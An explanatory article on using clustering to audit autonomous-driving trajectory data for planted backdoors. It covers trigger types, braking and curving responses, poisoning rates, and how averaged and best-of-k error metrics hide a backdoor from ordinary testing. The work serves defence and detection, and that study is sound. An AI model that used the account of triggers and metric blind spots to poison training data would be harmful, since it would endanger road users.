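# Clustering to Find Backdoors in Autonomous Driving Data and Guide Manual Inspection

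## Planted faults in driving data and what an audit looks for

Self-driving cars use recordings of past traffic to learn how nearby road users are likely to move. An attacker who alters those recordings can plant a backdoor, a hidden link between a particular event and a response the attacker chooses. The model learns the link during training and behaves normally until the event occurs. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in 2017, in image classifiers. In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023), Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues at EPFL and the car-parts maker Valeo planted them in a model that predicts how traffic will move.

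An audit of driving data looks for such tampering. The datasets hold tens of thousands of samples, too many to view one by one, and clustering is one way to choose which to view. It groups similar samples, in the hope that the planted ones end up together. In December 2023, researchers at EPFL and Valeo.ai called it a promising aid to manual inspection. In the April 2024 version of the paper, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2024) wrote that it did not beat looking at random samples.

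### Predicting where traffic will go

Trajectory prediction uses the recent movement of nearby road users and the map to forecast where they will move in the next few seconds. Researchers call any road user in a recorded scene an agent, and the one whose path the model must predict the target agent.

A self-driving car is in the right-hand lane of a city street. The target agent drives slightly ahead of it in the left-hand lane, and a third car, some way behind the target, brakes. Drivers rarely react to what happens behind them, so a sound model predicts that the target will carry on straight, and the self-driving car keeps its speed. If the model instead predicted that the target would cut across to the right, the self-driving car might brake hard or swerve to avoid a manoeuvre that the target never makes.

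A training sample captures one moment in a scene like this. It contains the agents' positions over the preceding second or two, a map of the road, and the path the target agent then took. Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, a public challenge from the robotaxi company, uses this format. Entrants receive one second of past movement and a map, and predict the positions of up to eight agents over the following eight seconds. A companion challenge, *Interaction Prediction*, uses the same format for two agents whose movements affect each other.

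The label, which is the answer the model is trained to predict, is the target's recorded future, the path it really took. In an image dataset, a person has to label each photograph, but here the label comes from recording the traffic for a few more seconds. A false label is therefore harder to spot. Anyone who opens the file can see that a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is wrong, but a false recorded future in which a car slows down looks like ordinary driving.

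### How a model learns a backdoor

Gu and colleagues built the first widely known backdoor, BadNets, in 2017. They added a small pattern to some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learns to associate the pattern with that class and later assigns any image containing the pattern to it, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025). In BadNets, the classifier labelled a stop sign with a flower on it as a speed-limit sign. In the handwritten-digit version of the experiment, they altered a tenth of the training data. The pattern then worked more than 99% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary digits fell by only 0.17% (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*).

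A trigger is the event that activates a backdoor. The planted response is the output the attacker wants when the trigger appears, which Messaoud and colleagues call the trigger-activated response, or TAR. The poisoning rate is the share of samples someone has tampered with.

No special training method is necessary. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make its total error, or loss, as small as possible, and Guo and colleagues write that total as two sums:

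$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i),\,\tilde{y}_i\big)$$

Here x is an input, y its label, f the model's output and L the error on one sample; the tilde marks poisoned samples. Only someone who knows which samples are poisoned can separate the two sums, because the training program processes all the samples as one list. Training can reduce both sums at once because the trigger is present in the poisoned samples and largely absent from the clean ones, so a model that reacts to the trigger can fit both kinds. In the street scene, the poisoned samples would be a few hundred in which a car brakes behind the target and the recorded future shows the target turning right. If the clean data contain many similar scenes in which the target drives on, they conflict with the poisoned samples and make the link between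 the braking and the right turn harder to learn.

In an image classifier the planted response is one class out of a fixed list. In trajectory prediction it is a path, which can take any shape and can vary with the speed of the car. Messaoud and colleagues used two:

- Brake: the target slows down but stays on its original course.
- Curve: the target turns right, possibly leaving its original course.

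They chose these because most paths in their dataset run straight, so that a planted response would differ clearly from what was already there. It made the attack easy to measure, and presumably made the planted paths easier to find as well. Their triggers fall into four families, which differ greatly in how readily the model learns them:

- Spatial: a vehicle is at a set position relative to the target, for instance 25 metres behind it.
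- Temporal: a vehicle performs a manoeuvre over time, such as braking, wherever it happens to be.
- Behavioural: two agents move in a coordinated way, for instance one copying the other.
- Composite: a combination of these, such as braking at a set position.

Later versions of the work use "dynamic" or "kinetic" for temporal triggers and "multi-agent" or "coordinated" for behavioural ones. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) demonstrated that other vehicles' movements can also serve as triggers in driving agents that learn to control the car directly.

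### What the attacker can do

A threat model describes what an attacker can and cannot do. In the one that Messaoud and colleagues described in April 2024, the attacker can alter a fraction of the training data, including the recorded futures, but cannot control the training procedure, the loss or the finished model. Once the model is in use, the attacker drives near the victim, a self-driving car, and performs the trigger to make the victim do something dangerous, such as leave its lane.

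The attacker's trigger has to be a manoeuvre that a real car can perform without endangering its driver. The planted response is only a model's output, so nobody has to drive it, but it is still kept roughly drivable because a defender would easily notice an impossible path. An auditor working under this threat model should therefore expect planted responses to look like slightly odd driving. Searching for impossible motion, such as a car jumping ten metres sideways, will mostly find data errors.

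The December 2023 tests used poisoning rates from 5% to 30%. The training set had 32,186 samples, so 5% is about 1,600 samples, which could come from far fewer recordings because each 20-second recording yields several. The journal version, *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2025, *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*), adds a second dataset and a second model and again finds 5% sufficient. Because the 2023 tests did not go below 5%, they do not show whether lower rates would also work. Guo and colleagues cite an attack on face recognition that succeeded more than 90% of the time with about one poisoned sample in 10,000. That result may not carry over to driving data, but it is a reason not to design an audit that can only find poisoning at 5% and above.

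The threat model also determines what the defender has access to. If the attacker only tampers with the data and someone else trains the model, the trainer can inspect the training set. A company that buys a finished predictor may not have the training set, in which case it can only test the model and monitor its inputs.

### Who handles the data

Messaoud and colleagues ran their experiments on nuScenes, a public dataset whose recordings passed through many people's hands before any model was trained on them. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) explain in *nuScenes* that the company nuTonomy sent two small electric cars through Boston and Singapore, each with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Staff selected 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each by hand. Expert annotators then marked every road user with a three-dimensional box twice per second of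 recording, and other people annotated the maps. The company put the dataset online for anyone to download for non-commercial research.

The boxes matter most here because the sequence of an agent's boxes is its track, both past and future. Someone who can move boxes can change a recorded future without altering any camera images, though an auditor who still has the images can compare them with the boxes. Caesar and colleagues deliberately picked scenes with dense junctions, rare vehicles, jaywalkers and other awkward situations, so even the untampered data contain plenty of unusual driving, and unusual driving alone is weak evidence of tampering.

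*AI Data Security* (May 2025), by the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI with Australian, British and New Zealand partners, lists who might interfere with training data in general: third parties who collect or curate it, insiders, and intruders who reach it over a network after an organisation has taken it in. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of attacks on these vehicles, adds that attackers could intercept the data pipeline during collection, before a finished dataset exists.

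The agencies recommend keeping a record of where data came from, signing each version digitally and computing hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the file. An audit should begin with these measures because they take little effort and a mismatched hash may end the search within a minute. But a matching hash only shows that the file has not changed since the hash was computed. If an annotation contractor delivered false boxes on the first day, every later check will pass, and somebody will have to inspect the content to find them. The experiments do not show how often such faults occur outside the laboratory, because the researchers poisoned their own copies of nuScenes.

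### Why good test scores are no reassurance

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and NIST notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually detects it. A backdoor barely changes general performance. It escapes notice in trajectory prediction because of how researchers score predictions.

They use two distances. The average displacement error, ADE, is the mean distance in metres between the predicted path and the recorded one, over all points in time. The final displacement error, FDE, is the distance at the last point:

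$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t-p_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat{p}_T-p_T\rVert$$

where p is the recorded position at each of T moments and p̂ the predicted one. Suppose the target drives straight at 10 metres per second, so that after one, two, three and four seconds it has covered 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres. A backdoored model predicts braking: 8, 14, 18 and 20 metres. The errors are 2, 6, 12 and 20 metres, which gives an ADE of 10 metres and an FDE of 20.

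A test containing the trigger would expose that bad prediction, but ordinary test data hardly ever contain it. Only the attacker knows how to run such a test. Messaoud and colleagues started from a clean model with an ADE of 3.5 metres and poisoned 5% of the training data with a composite trigger. The average error on clean data rose by less than a metre. When the trigger appeared and the planted response was braking, the error against the target's true path rose to 6.7 metres.

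Test scores can be even more misleading if the test data come from the same source as the training data, because the attacker may have altered the test data too. If so, the planted path counts as the correct answer in the tampered samples, and a model that has learned the backdoor scores better on them than a model that has not.

The custom of allowing several guesses hides still more. A driver approaching a junction may turn or go straight, so many models predict several possible paths, and it would be unfair to penalise a sensible prediction merely because the driver chose otherwise. Researchers therefore score only the best of k paths:

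$$\text{MinADE}_k=\min\big(\text{ADE}_1,\dots,\text{ADE}_k\big)$$

MinFDE works the same way. In the earlier example of the car that drives straight on, suppose the model predicts five paths. Four show the car braking, each with an ADE of 10 metres. The fifth puts it at 10, 19, 29 and 39 metres, for an ADE of 0.75 metres. The model's score is the lowest ADE, 0.75 metres, which is excellent even though four of the five predictions are wrong in the way the attacker wanted. The score does not reflect the problem this creates for a car that plans its own movements around those four predictions.

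Messaoud and colleagues note that an attack affecting only the losing paths would leave ADE and FDE on clean data unchanged, though they left a detailed study for later. They also found that, with five guesses, a model never exposed to the planted braking path came within 3.3 metres of it on average. Allowing several guesses therefore narrows the measured gap between a clean model and a backdoored one from both sides. In April 2024 they proposed the miss rate as a clearer sign of a successful attack. It counts a miss when none of the predicted end points falls within a set distance of the true one. This yes-or-no measure is easier to read, but one good end point out of five is enough to avoid a miss, so it also fails to detect attacks that affect only the losing paths.

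### Sorting samples with k-means

Since the auditor can learn so little from the scores, they examine the samples. Messaoud and colleagues sorted recorded futures with k-means, a clustering algorithm that divides samples into k groups, where k is a number the auditor chooses. The algorithm starts from k provisional centres, often random samples. It then repeatedly assigns every sample to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its assigned samples. It stops when a round changes nothing.

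Six recorded futures are enough to show this. Each is represented only by the distance the target covers, and the six distances are 10, 12, 14, 36, 40 and 44 metres. Suppose k is 2 and the starting centres are a poor choice, 10 and 12.

| Round | Centres | Group A | Group B | New means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 12 | 10 | 12, 14, 36, 40, 44 | 10 and 29.2 |
| 2 | 10 and 29.2 | 10, 12, 14 | 36, 40, 44 | 12 and 40 |
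| 3 | 12 and 40 | 10, 12, 14 | 36, 40, 44 | 12 and 40 |

The bad starting centres did not change the final groups here. With thousands of samples they can, so analysts usually run the algorithm several times from different starting centres and keep the result with the tightest groups. A real path takes more than one number to describe. A path of twelve points, each with two coordinates, becomes a list of 24 numbers, and the algorithm measures distance across all 24.

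Group A now contains three cars that covered very little ground. They may be the attacker's work, or they may just be approaching a red light. The arithmetic cannot distinguish the two cases, so the paper presents clustering as a way to speed up manual inspection rather than as an automatic detector. An auditor can also cluster other things, such as the model's predictions or its activations (the numbers a network computes internally for a given input), but a person still has to inspect the resulting groups.

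### Three questions for the auditor

The criterion for a successful audit depends on what the auditor wants to know. The most modest question is whether the dataset is poisoned at all. One confirmed planted sample shows that it is. If an inspection finds none, the auditor can't be quite certain that the dataset is clean, because that conclusion depends on how likely an inspection of that size was to find a planted sample if any existed.

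Identifying which samples are poisoned is much harder than judging whether a dataset contains any. Guo and colleagues distinguish detectors that do one from detectors that do the other, and they assess detectors by the share of poisoned samples caught and the share of clean samples left alone. Both rates matter to anyone who plans to delete the poisoned samples and retrain the model. Any poisoned samples that remain may be enough to preserve the backdoor, and clean samples deleted by mistake may be the rare examples of hard braking that a driving model needs.

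The auditor may also want to know what the trigger is, perhaps to test a model already on the road or to warn others who use the same data. NIST treats trigger reconstruction as a separate class of defence and notes that these methods generally assume a fixed pattern, such as the same patch in every image. A braking manoeuvre that depends on the car's initial speed does not fit that assumption well. A cluster of recorded futures does not identify the trigger either, because its members are alike in what the target did next, and the trigger is in the earlier movement of another agent. The auditor has to look for it in the full scenes.

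All three questions are hard to answer because, as NIST reports from work by Khaddaj and colleagues, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. For example, a pattern of cars turning right when the car behind them brakes could be planted, or it could be how drivers in some city behave. An auditor who clusters recorded futures assumes that planted paths resemble one another more closely than they resemble genuine driving.

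## Clustering recorded and predicted vehicle paths

An auditor of labelled images can examine one class at a time, but paths have no classes, so the auditor examines clusters of similar paths instead. Whether planted paths fall into one cluster depends heavily on how the auditor prepares the paths and measures the distance between them. Defences built for classifiers don't carry over to paths either. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024), which studies image networks that output numbers, reports that these defences cannot identify which of infinitely many possible responses the attacker planted.

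### Preparing the paths

Driving datasets usually store positions in map coordinates. A car that drives 40 metres north in Boston and one that drives 40 metres east in Singapore have made the same movement, but their coordinates look nothing alike. The auditor therefore moves every path into the target agent's own frame. They subtract the target's position at the moment of prediction, p₀, and rotate the result so that the car's heading at that moment, θ, points along the first axis:

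$$p'_t = R(-\theta)\,(p_t-p_0)$$

Here R(−θ) rotates by −θ. Both cars now finish at (40, 0), which is 40 metres straight ahead. *FEND* (2023), a method for improving predictions of rare movements, normalises starting points and initial directions before clustering for the same reason. If the car is standing still, the heading should come from its annotated box, because a few centimetres of jitter in its position can make it appear to move in any direction.

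This frame discards the location but keeps the shape of the road. A car that follows a bend to the right gets nearly the same coordinates as a car that turns right off a straight road. An auditor with a good map can instead measure how far the car travels along its lane and how far it strays from the lane's centre. Paths that follow genuine bends then become straight lines, a planted curve that leaves the lane stands out, and planted braking on a bend matches planted braking on a straight road. However, every path then depends on the map and, at a junction, on which of several lanes is chosen.

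The next step is to flatten each path into a list of 24 numbers. The recorded future in a nuScenes sample usually lasts six seconds, as *ITPNet* (2024) describes, with two positions per second and two coordinates per position. *Virtual Target Trajectory Prediction for Stochastic Targets* (2025) rotates, shifts and flattens paths in this way, runs k-means, and then reshapes each cluster's mean into a path. An auditor can do the same and plot one average path per cluster before opening any scene.

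*Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2020) leaves parked cars out of training, along with agents that disappear from the recording before the six seconds are up. An auditor can safely skip whatever the training program skips, since the model never learns from it. The paper also drops cars that move less than a metre in six seconds, but only during evaluation. Copying that filter into an audit would be a mistake, because planted braking could stop a slow car within a metre.

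### Whether to scale by speed

The braking response that Messaoud and colleagues planted depends on the target's initial speed, so a fast car travels farther than a slow one before it stops, even though the attacker gave both the same instruction.

In this example, seven cars drive straight ahead, so only forward distance matters. A, B and C have planted future paths in which they slow at a constant rate and stop after four seconds. D, E and F continue at a nearly constant speed, and G is a genuine car stopping for a red light. The table shows each car's group when k-means divides the seven paths into the three tightest groups, first using distances in metres and then using distances divided by each car's initial speed.

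| Car | Initial speed (m/s) | Metres ahead after 2 s and 4 s | Group in metres | Divided by initial speed | Group after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, planted | 5 | (7.5, 10) | 1 | (1.5, 2.0) | 1 |
| B, planted | 10 | (15, 20) | 1 | (1.5, 2.0) | 1 |
| C, planted | 15 | (22.5, 30) | 2 | (1.5, 2.0) | 1 |
| D, steady | 5 | (10, 21) | 1 | (2.0, 4.2) | 2 |
| E, steady | 10 | (20, 39) | 2 | (2.0, 3.9) | 2 |
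| F, steady | 15 | (30, 60) | 3 | (2.0, 4.0) | 2 |
| G, red light | 10 | (14, 17) | 1 | (1.4, 1.7) | 3 |

Before scaling, path C is 12.5 metres from B but only 9.3 metres from E, the path of a car that never braked. The planted paths fall into two clusters, each with a purity (the share of a cluster's samples that are poisoned) of 50%. After scaling, the three planted paths coincide and purity rises to 100%. A scaled value of 1.5 is the distance the car would have covered in 1.5 seconds at its initial speed.

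The red-light car gets its own group only because k is 3. With k = 2, it joins the planted cars, and purity falls to 75%. Real planted paths will not coincide exactly, and a real dataset holds many cars like G, including some whose braking almost exactly matches the attacker's formula.

Scaling also causes problems. A car that creeps forward at 0.2 metres per second and then drives off for 20 metres gets a scaled value of 100, and a few such values can occupy a whole k-means cluster. The simplest fix is to cluster slow-starting cars separately, say those below one metre per second. Scaling also separates planted paths that have the same size in metres at every speed. A sideways shift of two metres becomes 0.4 for a car at 5 metres per second and 0.13 for one at 15. Since the auditor does not know which kind of response to expect, and k-means takes little compute, it makes sense to run it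 with and without scaling.

*Quantifying the Complexity of Standard Benchmarking Datasets for Long-Term Human Trajectory Prediction* (2020) goes further and removes speed altogether, to group movements that differ only in scale. This would suit a search for planted curves, but it could erase planted braking, which changes only the car's speed and not its course.

The more recent *SparseDriveV2* (2026), a system that plans a self-driving car's own route, runs k-means separately on the geometric shapes of paths and on their speed profiles. In an audit, planted curves should appear among the shapes and planted braking among the speed profiles. The system cuts every shape to the same length, but a car that stops after 20 metres has no shape beyond that point. The auditor would have to list such cars separately, or the shape analysis would omit them.

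### Measuring the distance between two paths

Plain k-means compares two paths p and q point by point:

$$d(p,q)=\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t-q_t\rVert^2}$$

This is fast, but it gives late points most of the weight, because differences between paths tend to grow with time. In the braking example that illustrated ADE, the gaps were 2, 6, 12 and 20 metres. Their squares add up to 584, of which the last point contributes 400. The clusters therefore mainly reflect where cars ended up, and a car that swerves early and returns to its lane looks almost the same as one that never swerved. An auditor who cares about such movements can cluster speeds or accelerations instead of positions.

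Dynamic time warping is the usual alternative to comparing recordings point by point. *Driving pattern interpretation based on action phases clustering* (2024) explains that two recordings may show the same trend without lining up in time. Suppose one car's speed over four seconds is 10, 10, 6 and 2 metres per second, and another's is 10, 6, 2 and 2. The second car slows down in the same way, but a second earlier. Point by point, the speeds differ by 0, 4, 4 and 0. Time warping can match one point with several, so it pairs each 10 with a 10, the 6 with the 6 and each 2 with a 2, for a total distance of zero.

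The method finds the cheapest such matching step by step. With γ(i, j) as the lowest cost of matching the first i points of one series with the first j of the other,

$$\gamma(i,j)=d(r_i,s_j)+\min\big[\gamma(i-1,j),\;\gamma(i,j-1),\;\gamma(i-1,j-1)\big]$$

where r and s are the two series and d is the distance between two of their points.

The flexibility of time warping may harm an audit. Planted braking presumably starts at the moment of prediction in every tampered sample, because the recorded future starts there, whereas genuine drivers brake whenever the light changes. Time warping removes this difference in timing and so moves genuine braking closer to planted braking. It is useful if the auditor suspects a planted response that starts at varying moments.

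Dynamic time warping is also slow, a drawback that *From Mobile Data to Business Insights* (2026) lists in its comparison of path distances. The nuScenes training set of 32,186 samples contains about 518 million pairs, and methods that use a full table of distances must compare them all. K-means with 20 clusters makes about 644,000 comparisons per round. A faster approximation called FastDTW reduces the time per pair for long recordings, but these paths have only twelve points, so the slowness comes mainly from the number of pairs.

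Warped paths have no simple mean either, so the clustering algorithm also has to change. *Fast maneuver recovery from aerial observation* (de Moura, Gervreau-Mercier et al., 2024) clustered the paths of cars, cyclists and pedestrians that drones had filmed at German intersections and roundabouts. It represented each cluster by its medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. Because a medoid is a real sample, an auditor can open its scene and inspect it.

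The researchers compared k-medoids, which works like k-means but with medoids as centres, with hierarchical clustering, which starts with each path as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. On 3,819 cars at a roundabout, hierarchical clustering took 0.57 seconds on average, while k-medoids took 330 seconds. Hierarchical clustering also separated the manoeuvres better. Clustering with time warping still grouped together some paths that shared most of their route but began or ended differently, so the researchers clustered again on the start and end points. In the target's own frame, all paths start at the same point, so an audit would need only the end points for this step.

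### How many clusters

K-means needs k in advance. One common guide is the silhouette score, a measure from −1 to 1 of how well separated the clusters are. For a single sample,

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where a is its mean distance to the other members of its cluster and b its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The analyst averages s over all samples and picks the k with the highest average. The elbow method is cruder: raise k until further clusters barely reduce the scatter inside them.

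Neither guide was made for finding a small group of poisoned samples. If 5% of the samples are poisoned, the other 95% largely determine the score. When de Moura and colleagues clustered pedestrian paths at one intersection, plain hierarchical clustering had a silhouette score of 0.70. The version with the extra round on start and end points scored 0.58, yet its clusters were tighter and held fewer stray paths. They concluded that the silhouette score is misleading when many clusters lie close together. This matters to an auditor because strays inside a neat cluster may be the planted samples.

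The suspected size of the planted group is a better starting point for choosing k. If 5% of samples are poisoned and k is below 20, the average cluster is larger than the entire planted group, so planted paths will probably share a cluster with clean ones unless they lie far from all other paths. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the same applies when k is below 100. A larger k may split the planted group and gives an auditor more clusters to inspect. *FEND* runs k-means at several levels of detail, and an auditor can do the same and note which paths stay together as k rises. The ranges de Moura and colleagues tried for cars, from 5 to 28 clusters, are a weak guide because each applied to a single location, where the road layout limits the number of routes.

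Density-based methods do not require choosing the number of clusters, k, in advance. DBSCAN, the best known, builds clusters from samples that have at least a set number of neighbours within a set radius, and leaves the rest unassigned. *SceneMotion* (2024), a model that jointly forecasts the movements of all agents in a scene, applies DBSCAN to predicted positions because the algorithm finds a suitable number of clusters itself. Outliers also cannot shift a cluster's centre, as they can in k-means.

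The auditor must still choose a single radius for the whole dataset. Straight driving is common, so its paths lie very close together, while genuine turns are sparse. A radius wide enough to connect the turns may also link planted braking to ordinary driving through a chain of paths with progressively gentler braking. A narrow radius leaves rare movements unassigned, including planted ones if there are few of them. De Moura and colleagues discarded single-member clusters, which made sense for their purpose, but an audit should keep them on a separate list.

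### Which clusters to open first

When there are dozens of clusters and limited time, tightness is a better guide to which clusters to review first than size alone, since a small cluster may contain only U-turns. If a single formula produced the planted paths, they should vary less, after scaling, than the paths of many different drivers. Clusters of cars that stand still or drive perfectly straight are also tight, so the auditor should look for tight clusters whose average path includes a clear change of speed or direction.

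*Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026) offers a way to measure this. After running k-means on recorded paths, it describes each cluster by a mean path μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the members vary around the mean and in which directions. The probability that path x belongs to cluster k is then

$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}$$

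where 𝒩 is the normal distribution and π is the cluster's share of all samples. An auditor could use Σ to rank clusters by tightness and the probabilities to pick typical and borderline members. With 24 numbers per path, however, Σ has 300 separate entries, far too many to estimate from a cluster of 40 samples. Using only the positions after two, four and six seconds reduces it to 21.

Individual paths can be ranked without clustering. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) computes the time-warping distance between every pair of vehicle paths, corrects it for length, and takes each path's median distance to all the others. A path with a high median is unlike most driving. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a planted path's distances to other planted paths barely affect its median, so their similarity to one another doesn't conceal them.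 However, every rare genuine manoeuvre ranks just as high, and nuScenes includes many of these by design.

### The nuScenes experiment

Messaoud and colleagues tried path clustering on poisoned driving data in December 2023. They used composite triggers, the type they considered the most serious threat, and tested both the brake and the curve response. They planted the backdoors in a validation set of 9,041 nuScenes samples, ran k-means on the recorded future paths with various numbers of clusters, and counted the planted paths in each cluster.

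From those counts they calculated how many samples a person would have to view to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one planted future. Even at a poisoning rate of 5%, where the set contains some 450 planted samples, the total was below 200, or about 2% of the set. Using more clusters reduced the number of samples viewed from each cluster but increased the total, so a small number of clusters required less viewing. The calculation takes samples from every cluster and needs no ranking. It assumes that the person recognises a planted future on sight, and it relies on counts that only someone who planted the samples can know. Messaoud and colleagues reversed their favourable verdict in April 2024.

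The set-up also differs from a real audit because the researchers clustered an evaluation set containing futures they had planted. An auditor would normally cluster the training set, since the model learns the backdoor from it. The same tampering in the same kind of traffic should produce similar clusters, but the researchers did not test this. The clustering did not use a model, so the result does not depend on how well any model learned the backdoor, and it is not evidence about clustering a model's outputs.

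The paper gives two sizes for the validation set, 8,560 and 9,041, probably because nuScenes prediction data come in three parts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) lists 32,186 training samples, 8,560 "train-val" samples and 9,041 validation samples. The correct answers for the official test set are not public, so researchers often test on the official validation set and use the train-val part for checks during training. *ITPNet* calls the train-val part "validation" and the official validation set "test". The difference hardly affects the result, since 5% is either 428 or 452 samples, but a replication should state which part it uses.

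The clustering probably benefited from the absence of the particular braking pattern in the clean data. But rare genuine patterns also form clusters. When Messaoud and colleagues clustered nuScenes for a different part of the study, they found a cluster of cars that slow down, speed up and slow down again. An auditor might well have mistaken that cluster for tampering.

### Clustering what the model predicts

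An auditor who has the trained model can cluster its predictions, or the differences between its predictions and the recorded paths. No published study appears to have tested either on poisoned driving data. Later work on driving backdoors tried other defences. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* smoothed the paths and added noise during training, and *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors* filtered out agents to which the model gave unusually high weight. The case for clustering outputs therefore rests on reasoning and on experiments done for other purposes.

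Looking for large errors in the training data fails to expose planted samples for the same reason that tampered test data give good scores, which is that the planted path counts as the correct answer. In Messaoud and colleagues' measurements with a composite trigger and a braking response, 5% poisoning was enough to make the error on planted samples about the same as on clean ones. With a spatial trigger and 30% poisoning, the average error was 3.4 metres on planted samples and 3.9 metres on clean data, so ranking samples from largest to smallest error would have put the planted ones towards the bottom.

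A comparison model trained on data the auditor trusts has never learned the link between trigger and response, so when the trigger is present, its predictions can differ from those of the suspect model, which is trained on the data under audit. The following invented numbers illustrate the pattern. They give the distance in metres that a target driving at 10 metres per second covers in four seconds.

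| Scene | Recorded future | Suspect model | Trusted model | Recorded minus suspect | Recorded minus trusted | Suspect minus trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scene | 40 | 39 | 39 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Planted training sample | 20 | 22 | 39 | −2 | −19 | −17 |
| New recording with the trigger | 40 | 22 | 39 | 18 | 1 | −17 |

In the planted sample, the suspect model's error of 2 metres looks harmless, while the trusted model is wrong by 19 metres. In a new recording that happens to contain the trigger, with an unaltered future, the suspect model is wrong instead. The gap between the two models' predictions is large in both cases, so it is the most useful quantity to cluster, especially for an auditor who is unsure whether the recorded futures are genuine.

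Clustering the gaps, unlike clustering the recorded futures, can exclude unusual paths that are predictable. A car that stops for a red light has an unusual path, but a sound model may well predict it from the car's past movement and the map. The gap is then small, and the car drops out of the search. A planted stop with no visible cause leaves a large gap. The auditor should scale gaps by initial speed, for the same reason as with paths, and keep their direction, since a gap of 19 metres backwards and one of 19 metres to the right indicate different responses.

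Trusted data are hard to obtain, and two models disagree for many reasons unrelated to backdoors. A model trained in Singapore will mispredict some traffic in Boston. Even two models trained on identical data differ if training starts from different random values. The auditor can measure this variation by training two comparison models on the trusted data and clustering the differences between their predictions. A group that also appears there is not caused by the suspect data. If the same contractor annotated both the trusted and suspect datasets, models trained on each may have learned the same backdoor, in which case the difference between their predictions disappears.

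### Innocent clusters of errors

Prediction errors bunch together even in data nobody has tampered with. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes errors that alternate between a low state in routine traffic and a high state during dense traffic, abrupt manoeuvres or blocked sensor views. The high state lasts for several time steps. Since one nuScenes recording yields several samples, a single difficult episode can fill a cluster with nearly identical samples. Counting the separate recordings in a cluster, as well as the samples, guards against being misled by this.

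*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found such states in nuScenes and two other datasets, and found that errors switched between them more often at urban intersections than on highways. It also found that the state of the errors was only weakly related to what is visible in the scene. An auditor may therefore open a cluster of large errors, find nothing in the scenes to explain the errors, and wrongly conclude that someone planted them.

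The closest published test of clustering disagreements between models and recorded driving comes from traffic research. In *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion*, Hou, Kusari and Lin (2025) compared five formulas for how a driver follows the car ahead with almost two hours of recorded driving in highway congestion near Ann Arbor, Michigan. They fitted the formulas to this traffic and marked by hand the stretches where the formulas and drivers disagreed. They cut these stretches into 1,277 overlapping three-second segments and clustered them by time warping, using the accelerator position, whether the brake was on, and the acceleration. The elbow method gave five clusters.

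One cluster contained braking, and three covered steady acceleration and the transitions between accelerator and brake. In the last cluster, drivers mostly touched neither pedal. Video and vehicle data showed that the formulas failed because they do not account for drivers letting the car coast or letting the idling engine pull it slowly forward. Some other disagreements arose because drivers were distracted or saw that a neighbouring car was about to merge.

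Nobody had poisoned these data, so the study gives no detection rate. It shows that the method can reduce a long list of disagreements to a few groups that a person can explain, and that ordinary driving habits can account for whole groups. The study's formulas have few adjustable parameters, so they are very unlikely to learn a backdoor. An auditor without trusted data might therefore use them as a rough comparison model for braking. However, they predict only movement along the lane, so they could not help detect curves planted in the data.

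Hou and colleagues also report that the clusters became harder to interpret when they added speed and the distance to the car ahead. Time warping weighted every quantity equally, and the traffic conditions obscured what the driver did. An auditor who adds the positions of all surrounding agents, hoping to catch the trigger along with the response, could have the same problem. Clustering the target's movement alone and looking for the trigger afterwards is safer.

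### When the model predicts several paths

Many predictors output several possible paths for each scene, and the auditor must decide which to cluster. Taking the most probable path is simple, but it misses a backdoor that affects only the other paths. Using the path closest to the recorded future is worse, because one accurate path out of five makes the gap between the predicted and recorded paths small, just as it makes the test score look good.

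Joining all five paths into one long list creates a problem of order. In one scene the model may list "straight on" first and "turn right" second, and in the next scene the other way round. The two sets of predictions are the same, yet the lists are far apart. The auditor can instead try every way of pairing the paths and keep the smallest total distance:

$$D(P,Q)=\min_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{5} d\big(p_i,\,q_{\sigma(i)}\big)$$

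where P and Q are the two sets of predicted paths and σ runs through the possible pairings. Five paths have 120 pairings, which is manageable for one pair of scenes but adds up over millions of them.

Another option is to treat each predicted path as a separate sample. This removes the problem of order but discards the information about which paths belong together. *SceneMotion* illustrates the risk in a different task, checking whether the predicted positions of different vehicles come close to one another. With all the alternative futures merged, 29.42% of agents had predicted positions that clustered with those of other agents. Such clusters were less likely within any single future, because the model had usually resolved the conflict there. Merging alternatives can therefore produce groups that do not occur in any single predicted future.

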